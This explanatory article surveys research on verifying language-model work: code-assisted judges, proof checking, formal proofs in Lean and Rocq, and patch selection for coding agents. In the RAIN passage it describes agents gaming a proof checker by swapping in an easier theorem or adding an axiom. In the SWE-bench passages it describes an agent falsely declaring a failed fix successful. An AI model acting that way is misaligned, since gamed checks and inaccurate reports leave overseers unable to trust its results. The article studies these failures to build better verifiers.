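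T1 provides better evidence that code can help when compute is held equal. Its written verification took about 4,431 tokens per solution, and the program it used as a filter took about 611, so the filter added about 14% to the tokens used for checking. When Kang and colleagues adjusted for this, the filter still improved results. On MATH500, a 1-billion-parameter verifier with the filter beat an 8-billion-parameter verifier without it. But the model that wrote the programs had also been trained on examples from GPT-4o-mini, so some of the gain may come from that training.

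### Training a judge to use an interpreter

A model with a code interpreter won't necessarily use it well. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called TIR-Judge to use one well. It alternates between reasoning, writing Python and reading the output, and may run up to three programs before it scores a response or chooses between several.

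The training data consisted of about 26,000 examples from mathematics, programming, general reasoning, instruction following, chat and safety. For each verdict, the judge received the reward

$$R = C\,(0.1 + 0.9\,F)$$

Here *C* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. *F* is 1 if the output has the required format and the code runs without errors within the limit of three programs, and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore only 0.1 for a right verdict with broken code, and 0 for any wrong verdict. On chat and safety questions, the judge gets the full reward only if it runs no code, which teaches it when not to use code.

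One version began by imitating 10,000 checks by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned only from its own attempts. It alternated between reinforcement learning and imitating its own successful checks, favoring short ones. At 8 billion parameters, TIR-Judge-Zero was slightly better at choosing between two responses, averaging 75.7% across the first five tasks below, compared with 73.0% for the other version.

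The first three columns of results show the same base model, Qwen3-8B, without tools, with tools but no extra training, and with both tools and extra training (TIR-Judge-Zero). The last column shows RRM-7B, a judge of similar size that other researchers trained to reason in text only. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | No tools | Tools, no training | Tools and training | Text-only training (RRM-7B) |
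|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.9% |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 53.6% |
| Average of the five tasks above | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 65.4% |
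| Mixed instructions (IFBench) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 60.1% |
| Harder programming (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% | 63.4% |

Tools alone raised the average score by only 0.2 points, and Xu and colleagues call their effect negligible or negative. The average combines a 5-point gain in mathematics with losses on knowledge, science and programs. On mixed instructions, tools lowered the untrained judge's score by almost 9 points.

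The losses could be larger when the judge scored one response at a time. In that setting, tools raised its accuracy in mathematics from 64.2% to 72.4% but cut it on checkable instructions from 57.4% to 34.0%. Because ties count as half, a judge that gave every response the same score would get 50%, so many of the checks on instructions may have ended without a usable score. Syntax errors affected only about 5% of cases, so broken code can't be the main cause. Xu and colleagues saw Gemini 2.5 Flash keep calling the interpreter until it reached its limit, sometimes without finishing, and the untrained Qwen model may have done something similar.

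Tools and training together raised the average by 10 points. To see how much training would achieve alone, Xu and colleagues repeated it on the same data with code disabled. The judge with code did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

The judges trained by other researchers give a rough idea of where code matters most. RRM-7B scored 88.0% in mathematics, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3%, about the same as the much smaller TIR-Judge. On checkable instructions, however, the larger version reached only 60.2%, 20 points below TIR-Judge. Better reasoning in words can apparently make up for the lack of an interpreter in mathematics, but not when the judge has to count letters. (TIR-Judge had also trained on thousands of checkable instructions, so code may not explain the whole gap.)

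In one example, the instruction was to write a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. The untrained Qwen3-8B, working without tools, counted 23 Os in response A and 20 in response B, but preferred B because it supposedly had more. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60 and found that B wasn't entirely in capitals, so TIR-Judge chose A.

How much such a judge helps also depends on the solver. Qwen2.5-32B solved 3 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 on the first attempt. Selecting from 16 attempts raised this to 13 with the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero, 8 with RRM-7B, and 4 with self-consistency. The much stronger Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched on, solved 24 on the first attempt, 25 with either judge, and 26 with self-consistency.

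### Comparing an answer with a reference

A verifier may have to calculate even when it has a reference answer. Suppose the reference for the energy of a photon is 3.98 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and the candidate answers 2.48 electronvolts. Converting the candidate's answer gives 3.973 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which differs from the reference by about 0.2%. A program can calculate that difference exactly, but the verifier must still judge whether to accept it as rounding, and that judgment would change if the question had asked for four significant figures.

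In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) built a 4-billion-parameter verifier for such comparisons and gave it a Python interpreter and a unit converter. To find out what makes the comparisons difficult, they had three models grade 1.14 million answers three times each, then sorted the roughly 63,000 answers on which the grades disagreed. About 25% of these involved inaccurate calculation, and another 8% rounding or the endpoints of intervals. Most of the others involved format, missing parts or answers that didn't quite match the reference. An interpreter can therefore settle perhaps a third of the difficult cases.

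| Verifier | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier with tools | 91.9% | 89.7% | 95 |
| Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 84.1% | 82.4% | 870 |
| CoSineVerifier without tools, 4 billion parameters | 85.4% | 85.9% | 1 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 88.7% | 87.5% | 207 |

The verifier with tools writes about a ninth as much as its base model, so longer output can't explain this gain. Training explains part of it, since the version without tools, which was trained to give a one-word verdict, also beat that base model. The gap of 4 to 6.5 points between the two trained versions is only a rough estimate of what tools add, because the versions also have different starting models and training data.

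The verifier had to learn to use its tools. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on checks that used a tool from 76.9% to 90.0%. When Feng and colleagues skipped the earlier training stage, in which the verifier imitated successful tool use, it often got stuck calling tools repeatedly.

Unlike TIR-Judge's reward, theirs oddly gives the verifier an extra half point for running any program, even an irrelevant one. A right verdict earns 1 point without a tool and 1.5 with one, while a wrong verdict earns −0.5 without a tool and 0 with one.

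### A correct program for the wrong problem

Suppose a problem asks how many three-digit numbers contain the digit 7 exactly once, and a candidate answers 252. The verifier writes a program that goes through every number from 100 to 999 and counts those that contain a 7. The program outputs 252, so the verifier accepts the answer. But the program also counted numbers with more than one 7, such as 177 and 777, and the correct answer is 225.

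This is the characteristic failure of checking with code. The program calculates correctly, but the verifier misread the problem when writing it. The output can then make the wrong answer look more certain, because the program checked all 900 numbers exactly and the figure 252 doesn't show which condition it tested.

The risk is probably highest when the verifier bases its program on the candidate's reasoning, as in T1, because the program can then copy the candidate's misreading. Redoing the steps would likewise repeat the error about the shirts. A program written from the problem alone avoids this, unless the verifier also overlooks the word "exactly".

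A program that runs without errors is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In *AgentV-RL*, 88.2% of program runs finished normally when the verdict was correct, and 87.3% did when it was wrong. TIR-Judge-Zero's programs almost never failed, yet it chose the wrong response in about a quarter of the pairs. These figures don't show how many of the wrong verdicts came from misread problems. In *AgentV-RL*, at least half of the wrong verdicts involved no program.

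A faulty program can also reject a correct solution. In T1 such a rejection is final, because the later ranking includes only solutions that passed the filter. In GenPRM the language model makes the final judgment. When a program contradicted its written analysis, the larger model that wrote GenPRM's training examples kept reasoning until the two agreed. This lets a model repair a bad program, but it can also lead the model to abandon a correct result. Kang and colleagues found that, for a 1-billion-parameter model, their strict filter worked better than mixing code into the written reasoning, so a weak model may do better when it cannot overrule its program.

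A quick safeguard is to run the program on a smaller case that is easy to work out by hand. Among the two-digit numbers, 17 contain exactly one 7, but the faulty program would count 18 because it includes 77. The check works only if the two readings give different answers for the smaller case. A test on the numbers from 10 to 69 would miss the error, since none of them contains more than one 7.

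## Are proofs better checked by re-deriving them or by reading them closely?

A proof can fail even if every calculation in it is correct. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the smallest value of x² + y + z², where x = a/(b + c), y = b/(c + a) and z = c/(a + b), and a, b and c are not negative. The solution calculates that the expression equals 1 when a = b = c, and 2 when a = 0 and b = c = 1. It then concludes from these two values that the expression is never below 1. Both values are right, and so is the conclusion, but the solution doesn't prove it because infinitely many other cases remain unchecked.

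Recalculating the two values would confirm them, and a verifier that re-solved the problem blind would get 1 and accept the solution. Many proof problems have no answer to compare. When the task is to prove a stated theorem, every candidate ends with that theorem, so a verifier that compared conclusions would accept valid and invalid proofs alike, and its gain would be zero. Finding a second proof would show that the theorem is true, which the problem usually takes for granted, but if that proof follows a different route, it is no evidence for or against the candidate.

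Re-deriving a proof means working out for oneself whether each claim follows from what the proof has already shown. A close reader instead goes through the argument looking for errors, and works out a step only if it seems suspicious.

An inference can fail because the claim is false or because the proof doesn't support the claim. How much support a claim needs depends on the audience. In the proof-checking experiments of Nie and colleagues, the rules for olympiad solutions make a missing nontrivial argument a reason to reject, while the rules for research-level proofs allow a sketch of that argument if it states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it.

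### Weak verifiers accept nearly every step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from ten recent olympiad-level competitions. Human experts then spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or used a result without justifying it. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

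The table gives scores for some of the 29 tested verifiers. Each score is the average of the share of correct items the verifier accepted and the share of wrong items it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Verifier | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 83.9% |
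| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The weaker language models failed by accepting almost everything. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the error.

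Increasing gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high raised its combined score on steps from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100, while taking the majority vote of up to 16 low-effort attempts barely changed it. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to work through steps in order, so repeated short attempts can't replace a longer one. The results would also fit a model that re-derives inferences when it has room to, but they didn't examine what the extra text contained.

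Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers grade their own steps. On nearly every problem, a model graded more of its steps correctly than it had written correctly, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a verifier can beat the solver's score while missing many errors. Accepting every step gives a verifier the same score as the solver, so it scores higher whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. If six steps out of ten are correct, a verifier that accepts those six and catches two of the four errors scores 80% against the solver's 60%, even though it misses half of the errors.

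Human experts miss errors too. Nie and colleagues rechecked the Hard2Verify solutions and concluded that five of the 42 approved ones were wrong. One of the five concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and an ant that walks along their sides. The solution wrongly claims that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle, arguing that one stopping partway would create a corner shared by three pieces. But if you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the lower half vertically, the vertical cut ends in the middle of the upper piece's side, where only the two lower pieces have a corner. The rest of the proof depends on the false claim. The theorem is true, so solving the problem again would not have exposed the error, but testing this claim on a small case does.

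### Checking one step at a time

The most direct way to re-derive a proof's inferences is to give the verifier one step at a time. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this with having the same models check the whole solution in a single pass.

Fang and colleagues first tested models on pure arithmetic. Each solution starts with a row of four-digit numbers and adds each neighbouring pair to get the next row, until one number remains. Half the solutions contained one wrong digit. With eight starting numbers there are 28 additions, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 out of 100 when it checked them all in one pass. It scored 98.1 when it received each addition separately. The single-pass prompt also told the models to examine each equation, and their written checks appeared to do so, but the researchers conclude that these checks were not faithful.

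Their second test used solutions in ordinary prose from ProcessBench. The verifier received one new paragraph and the earlier paragraphs that had passed, and judged only whether the new one was correct. On the olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-72B located 49.4% of the errors this way, up from 33.7%, but accepted 84.0% of the correct solutions, down from 88.5%. Llama-3.3-70B located 57.0% of the errors, up from 30.9%, but accepted only 64.6% of the correct solutions, down from 90.0%.

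The improvement is much smaller here than in the arithmetic test. An addition contains everything needed to redo it, but a paragraph of a proof may contain several inferences, and the prompt doesn't require the verifier to work them out. Checking each paragraph separately also takes many more calls, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation. Because a solution passes only if every paragraph does, the verifier has many chances to reject a correct one.

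### Repairing a proof without noticing

When a verifier re-derives an inference, it may find a good argument for a step that the candidate never justified, and then accept the step. Recalculating a number doesn't carry this risk. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found this failure in all the models whose wrongful acceptances they examined. In one case, gpt-oss-120b invented a central missing justification and passed the proof, much as the judges in the logic puzzles supplied a missing rule. In another case, it repeated the candidate's invalid combination of inequalities without re-deriving the result, and approved it.

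Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on human-graded olympiad proofs. Averaged over correct and flawed proofs, accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap in consistency, or how often three runs on the same proof gave the same verdict, was larger, with the smaller models up to 25 points behind. The smaller models also accepted flawed proofs more often, by about 13 points on average, but rejected correct proofs only about one point more often.

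The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. When a prompt demanded strict evaluation of each step, most models accepted almost no incorrect proofs but rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model that checks strictly step by step can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

They had a coding agent revise a set of prompts until, for nearly every flawed proof in a sample of 140, at least one prompt led gpt-oss-120b to the right error. The final 12 prompts together found 137 of the errors, and the strictest one alone found 108. One of the most useful, called Proof Repair, has the verifier fix the proof and then reject it if the fix was more than trivial. The verifier still fills gaps by re-deriving what is missing, but its verdict now depends on how much it had to add.

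These prompts are too harsh to use alone, since some rejected more than a third of correct proofs. For ordinary grading, Naik and colleagues combined 12 model calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialized ones. A proof is accepted if at least eight calls return a passing verdict. On one set of proofs, this panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Part of the gain probably comes from making 12 calls instead of one, because combining votes makes verdicts steadier whichever prompts are used.

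*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that goes further and closes the gaps itself. In one run, an agent split an unresolved claim into minimal logical units and traced the many open steps back to a few underlying gaps. It first declared one claim flawed, then withdrew the objection because its counterexample didn't fit the exact statement. Once it had closed the underlying gaps, the remaining steps followed in order. This is full re-derivation, and it can establish that a theorem is true. But if the gaps were serious, the finished proof is partly the verifier's work, and the original should still fail as a submitted solution.

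### Proposing errors, then testing them

Nie and colleagues designed their own system, OSVerify, to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting hardly any valid ones. It separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they are real.

1. A language model splits the solution in two at a natural boundary and may split each part once more. This gives up to seven overlapping texts: the whole, two halves and four quarters.
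2. For each text, an error proposer receives the problem, the full solution and the part to focus on. It lists specific errors, naming the claim it disputes, what is wrong with it and why the proof depends on it.
3. For each proposed error, an error validator receives the problem, the full solution and that one objection. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial. The system repeats this 16 times.
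4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

The next table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b, without reference solutions or a proof checker. Putnam is an American university competition, and First Proof is a set of problems from mathematicians' current research.

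| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge reading the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 such judges | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The single judge scored zero because it rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs. A single yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to adjust, so the judge could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof, and the zeros don't mean that it caught no errors. With voting, the threshold can be set to reject a proof only when most or all judges agree. On the Putnam problems, OSVerify left 29.6% of the invalid solutions for a person to read, compared with 61.6% for voting.

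With only 50 valid Putnam solutions, the 5% limit allows two wrongful rejections, and the 70.4% varied by about 14 points when Nie and colleagues resampled the votes. They had chosen the thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring. In a stricter test, they set the thresholds on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no solutions, valid or invalid, because a threshold that protected valid proofs would have required more than the 16 votes available.

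Extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's advantage over voting. When each method used about 128,000 tokens per solution, with the best settings chosen afterwards, OSVerify caught 86.2% of invalid solutions and voting caught 41.4%. Increasing the vote from 16 judges to 64 barely changed its result on the Putnam problems, from 41.4% to 39.7%, evidently because repeated readings find much the same errors.

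### Is OSVerify re-deriving or reading?

The proposer checks a proof by reading it closely. Its prompt tells it to analyse the solution and list concrete errors, with no instruction to prove the theorem or rework each step. It has to assess whether the proof depends on a doubtful step and whether a competent reader could fill the gap by standard methods. Assessing whether the gap can be filled may take some derivation, but only for that step.

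The validator does more re-derivation, but of the objection rather than the proof. It must restate the disputed claim exactly and confirm that any counterexample in the objection meets every condition of the claim. In the rectangle problem, it would check that no three pieces share a corner in the divided square. The prompt also includes a warning that a missing explanation doesn't make a conclusion false.

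OSVerify is therefore mainly a form of closer reading that re-derives only the steps the proposer objects to. When it rejects a proof, it identifies a specific error that someone can inspect. Acceptance means only that no objection survived.

Its design assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one. On First Proof, Nie and colleagues compared how well gpt-oss-120b separated invalid from valid solutions with how well it separated real from unfounded objections. The chance that a randomly chosen bad item scored higher than a randomly chosen good one was 0.68 for solutions and 0.90 for objections. The comparison supports the assumption but doesn't test it in isolation, because the items differ, some unfounded objections may be easy to dismiss, and GPT-6 Astra supplied the labels for the objections.

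Another of their experiments suggests that more systematic checking can do better. Pseudo-formalization, another group's method, divides a proof into self-contained blocks and checks each one. With voting and the same 5% limit on wrongly rejecting valid solutions, it caught 89.6% of the invalid Hard2Verify solutions, compared with OSVerify's 84.7%. Adding OSVerify's validator raised this to 94.4%. When no wrongful rejections were allowed, voting over the blocks caught nothing, while the version with the validator caught 92.6%. That difference depends on a single valid solution, because there were only 37 and the 5% limit therefore allowed just one wrongful rejection.

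*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places in the proof and suggested repairs. It also found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed these mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. Liu helped develop OSVerify and worked on the Manin proof. The examples are selected successes, and there is no count of false alarms. Still, they show that repeated general review can miss an error that a targeted search finds.

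### Training a verifier or narrowing its task

Training can make a model better at verifying proofs without determining whether it re-derives them or reads them closely. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,904 proofs labelled valid or invalid. One way they got enough convincing wrong proofs was to hide key steps of reference proofs and have language models fill them in. For most of the data, they kept a proof only if five judgments from three language models agreed, then had people audit samples of each type. In the types that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels.

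Training raised accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Missing logic remained difficult, and the smaller model's accuracy on invalid proofs with this flaw rose from 42.7% to only 56.8%.

A proof's style also seems to affect how well models judge it. Yang and colleagues rewrote the test set in the style of a mathematics forum, a textbook and a research article. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.2%, 68.5% and 67.5% on these versions, compared with 76.8% on the originals. They call the model robust because it beat its untrained version on all three, but its scores still fell by 8 to 19 points, and training helped less than it did on the original proofs. If the rewriting preserved each proof's validity, the model was still judging partly by style.

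Yang and colleagues' system includes a "fluency judge" that checks the text the verifier writes during training, rather than the proof, and withholds the reward if that text is repetitive or garbled. Without it, the verifier could earn a reward for nonsense that happened to end in the right verdict. The standard training method also reinforced superficial acceptance, because it gave more weight to each word of a short reply, and early in training the verifier's acceptances were short while its rejections were long. Yang and colleagues changed the weighting to fix this.

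Sheng and colleagues gave each judge a narrower task. They rewrote inequality proofs as questions whose answer was either the best constant or the correct inequality sign, so one judge could check the answer against a reference. Four other judges each looked for one kind of fault in the steps: conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, unjustified rounding or wrong arithmetic. A solution had to pass all five judges. On 80 solutions, a single judge given the whole task agreed poorly with human graders, while the judges for examples, gaps and rounding agreed with them on 91%, 96% and 96%.

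The arithmetic judge, which extracts calculations and reruns them in Python, is the only one of the four that clearly re-derives anything. It was also the least accurate, agreeing with people on 71% of solutions. Sheng and colleagues don't break down its mistakes, but it has to pick out the right expressions and translate them into code before Python can run them.

Better arithmetic checking would catch few of the faults. Averaged over 29 models, the judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of solutions to new olympiad-level problems, unjustified generalization from examples in 59.7%, and wrong arithmetic in only 6.8%, although the arithmetic figure comes from the least reliable judge. Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges.

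### When a program checks every inference

Formal proof is the strictest form of re-derivation. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The kernel doesn't fill gaps, and polished wording doesn't affect it. It would not accept the two examples that opened this section as a proof, because they don't cover all values of a, b and c.

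The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. *RAIN* (2026), which covers software proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, lists ways an agent could satisfy a checker without completing the task. The agent could replace the theorem with an easier one, or add an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. RAIN's verifier therefore records the theorem before the agent starts, rejects the result if the theorem has changed, and checks for such shortcuts.

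A program can easily compare two versions of a formal statement, but confirming that the first version expresses what its author meant is much harder. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A statement can also apply to nothing. No number is both greater than 2 and less than 1, so a theorem about all such numbers is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean's kernel will accept a proof of it.

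*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that tests formal statements before anyone tries to prove them. It checks their meaning, tests them numerically and looks for empty statements. If a statement fails, an agent corrects simple faults, such as a wrong sign or a missing premise, and sends the rest to a person. The numerical test can expose a false formula, but a true formula can still differ from the intended one, so comparing meanings still requires careful reading.

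This problem has already arisen in major results. Liu describes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added force, which OpenAI released in September 2026 with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. In November, the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and released as a Lean formalization, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Nobody can read that much closely, but people can read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, which the kernel cannot check for them.

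## For software, does running the program beat reading it?

Few programs come with a machine-checked proof, so a verifier usually runs the program on some inputs or reads its code. Researchers have compared the two approaches mostly on bug fixes. An agent, a language model that can search and edit files and run commands, receives a software project and a bug report. It produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and a record of its reasoning, its actions and their results, often called a trajectory. Execution-based checking runs the patched program on tests. In execution-free checking, a model scores the patch, the trajectory or both without running anything.

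Neither running the program nor reading it is clearly better. The best model trained to judge patches by reading has chosen better patches than tests written by language models have, but it was trained on test results and sees the test output in agents' records. Combining reading and running has worked better than either alone where researchers have tried it.

### What a passed test shows

Running a program re-derives its behaviour only on the inputs tested. Suppose a function has to decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Versions A and B of the function are both wrong. Version A checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and version B also rules out every year divisible by 100.

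| Year tested | Correct answer | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1900 | No | Yes | No |

Version A passes the first three tests and fails the fourth, so a verifier with only the first three would accept it. The tests for 2023 and 2024 can't distinguish either version from a correct one. A reader who knows the rule would see immediately that version A has no condition for century years.

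Running the function shows what it returns, but the expected answer has to come from another source. When a language model writes the test, it can get that answer wrong. A model that uses the rule that century years are never leap years would write a test with "No" as the expected answer for 2000. If this faulty test were run with the tests for 2023 and 2024, version B would pass all three and a correct function would pass only two.

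Such mistakes are not easy to spot. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had 26 language models judge which of two programs, two repairs or two test cases was correct. Test cases were generally the hardest to judge.

### Tests and a reader choose among the same patches

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built one verifier of each kind and had both choose among the same patches. An agent with 32 billion parameters made 26 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Hidden tests determined which patches worked.

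The execution-based verifier first runs the project's existing tests, which catch patches that break working code, and keeps only the patches that do best on them. Then a second agent, also with 32 billion parameters, explores the project and writes a script of ten new tests for the reported bug. Jain and colleagues trained this agent on 2,203 examples of test writing by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A patch scores one point for each new test it passes.

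The execution-free verifier is a model with 14 billion parameters. It reads the bug report, the full record of the agent's attempt and the patch. Its score is the probability it gives to YES rather than NO, much as in *Generative Verifiers*. It was trained on 5,700 records, half from successful attempts and half from failed ones.

| How the patch is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| First attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
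| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Reader | 42.8% |
| Reader and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Reader, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among 26 attempts | 64.4% |

The tests and the reader were practically tied, since the 0.9-point difference is four or five problems out of 500. Both stopped improving as the number of candidates grew. The reader classified 71.8% of attempts correctly, but if only about a third of the attempts were successful, rejecting all of them would be correct about two thirds of the time. Jain and colleagues don't report classification accuracy for the tests, so the two methods can be compared only on how well they choose patches.

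#### Weak and misleading tests

For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. Many tests passed on the unfixed code, so they did not reproduce the bug, like a leap-year test that tries only 2023. Many others failed on the correct patch, mainly because the tests had bugs.

The 20% figure comes from a strict measure. Jain and colleagues count a test as separating the patches only if at least one correct patch passes and every wrong one fails, or the other way round. A test that rejects nine wrong patches out of ten therefore does not count, although it would help rank the patches. More candidates also make it more likely that at least one wrong patch passes.

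Some tests were misleading, not just weak. Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if a wrong patch passes it and every correct patch fails, as with the faulty test for 2000. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small group of problems.

#### What the reader relied on

The reader seems to have relied partly on the agent's own confidence. In one failed attempt to fix the mathematics library SymPy, the agent wrote that it had reproduced the issue, handled edge cases and kept the code compatible with older versions, and added, "Great! The fix works." The reader accepted the patch, and these remarks were among the passages that received the most attention inside the model as it reached its verdict. Attention shows which text the model was drawing on, but not whether the verdict would have changed without that text.

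Jain and colleagues also trained readers on less of the material. A reader that saw only the patch solved 37.6% of the problems, and one that saw everything except the agent's thoughts solved 41.4%, compared with 42.8% for the full version. They take the drop to 37.6% as evidence that the reader depends on cues such as the agent's thoughts, but most of the benefit came from the rest of the record, which includes the commands the agent ran and their output. That output can be real evidence, but it can also mislead, as when the agent's own script printed "SUCCESS" in the SymPy attempt.

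#### Why the combination did better

The combined verifier keeps only the patches the reader ranks highest, then adds each one's reader score to the number of generated tests it passes. The reader's score lies between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties. In the leap-year example, version A and a correct function both pass the tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000, so the reader's score would decide between them.

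The shortlist protects against misleading tests. If the faulty test for 2000 gives version B three points and the correct function two, the reader's fraction of a point is too small to reverse the order, so the reader can help only by keeping version B off the shortlist. Using a shortlist raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%.

Better tests helped as well. Replacing the trained agent's tests with those from an earlier system, Agentless, lowered the result to 48.8%. Writing more tests also helped more than generating more patches. Going from 16 to 21 attempts per problem raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3%.

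### A reader trained on more test results

The tie did not hold in a later paper. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a larger reader on up to 100,000 records, again turning its YES or NO verdict into a score, and used it to choose among 32 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares this reader with tests from Agentless and with the tests and the reader from DeepSWE, a later system that builds on Jain and colleagues' verifiers. Each column covers patches written by a different model.

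| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE reader | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM reader | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger model's patches, the Agentless tests and the DeepSWE reader both did worse than taking one attempt, while SWE-RM gained more than 7 points. Reading patches instead of running tests can't by itself explain SWE-RM's advantage, because the DeepSWE reader did slightly worse than the DeepSWE tests.

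One likely cause is how much text the reader can take in. Earlier readers mostly handled about 32,000 tokens. With that limit, Shum and colleagues' reader could score only 12.5% of the records and solved 67.4% of the problems, about the same as the DeepSWE tests. With room for 256,000 tokens, it could score all the records and solved 74.4% of the problems. The amount of training data also mattered, as readers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of candidates increased, because a single wrong patch with a mistakenly high score can be picked over a correct one.

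SWE-RM doesn't show that reading code can replace running tests. Shum and colleagues labelled its training records by running the tests that came with each task, so the reader learned to predict test results. Hidden tests also decide which patches count as correct on SWE-bench Verified. The experiment compares the reader with tests that other models generated, so it gives little evidence about how reading compares with tests written by the people who fixed the bug.

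#### Finer signals for training

A test suite gives all passing patches one reward and all failing patches another. A reader's score can rank the patches within each group, which is useful in training. But a reader that chooses patches well can still give bad rewards. Shum and colleagues compared two readers that improved patch selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with the first but collapsed with the second.

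To choose a patch, a reader only has to score a correct one highest, but in training its other scores matter too. The second reader was worse at separating successes from failures, and its scores were less well calibrated. When scores are well calibrated, attempts scored 0.9 succeed about 90% of the time.

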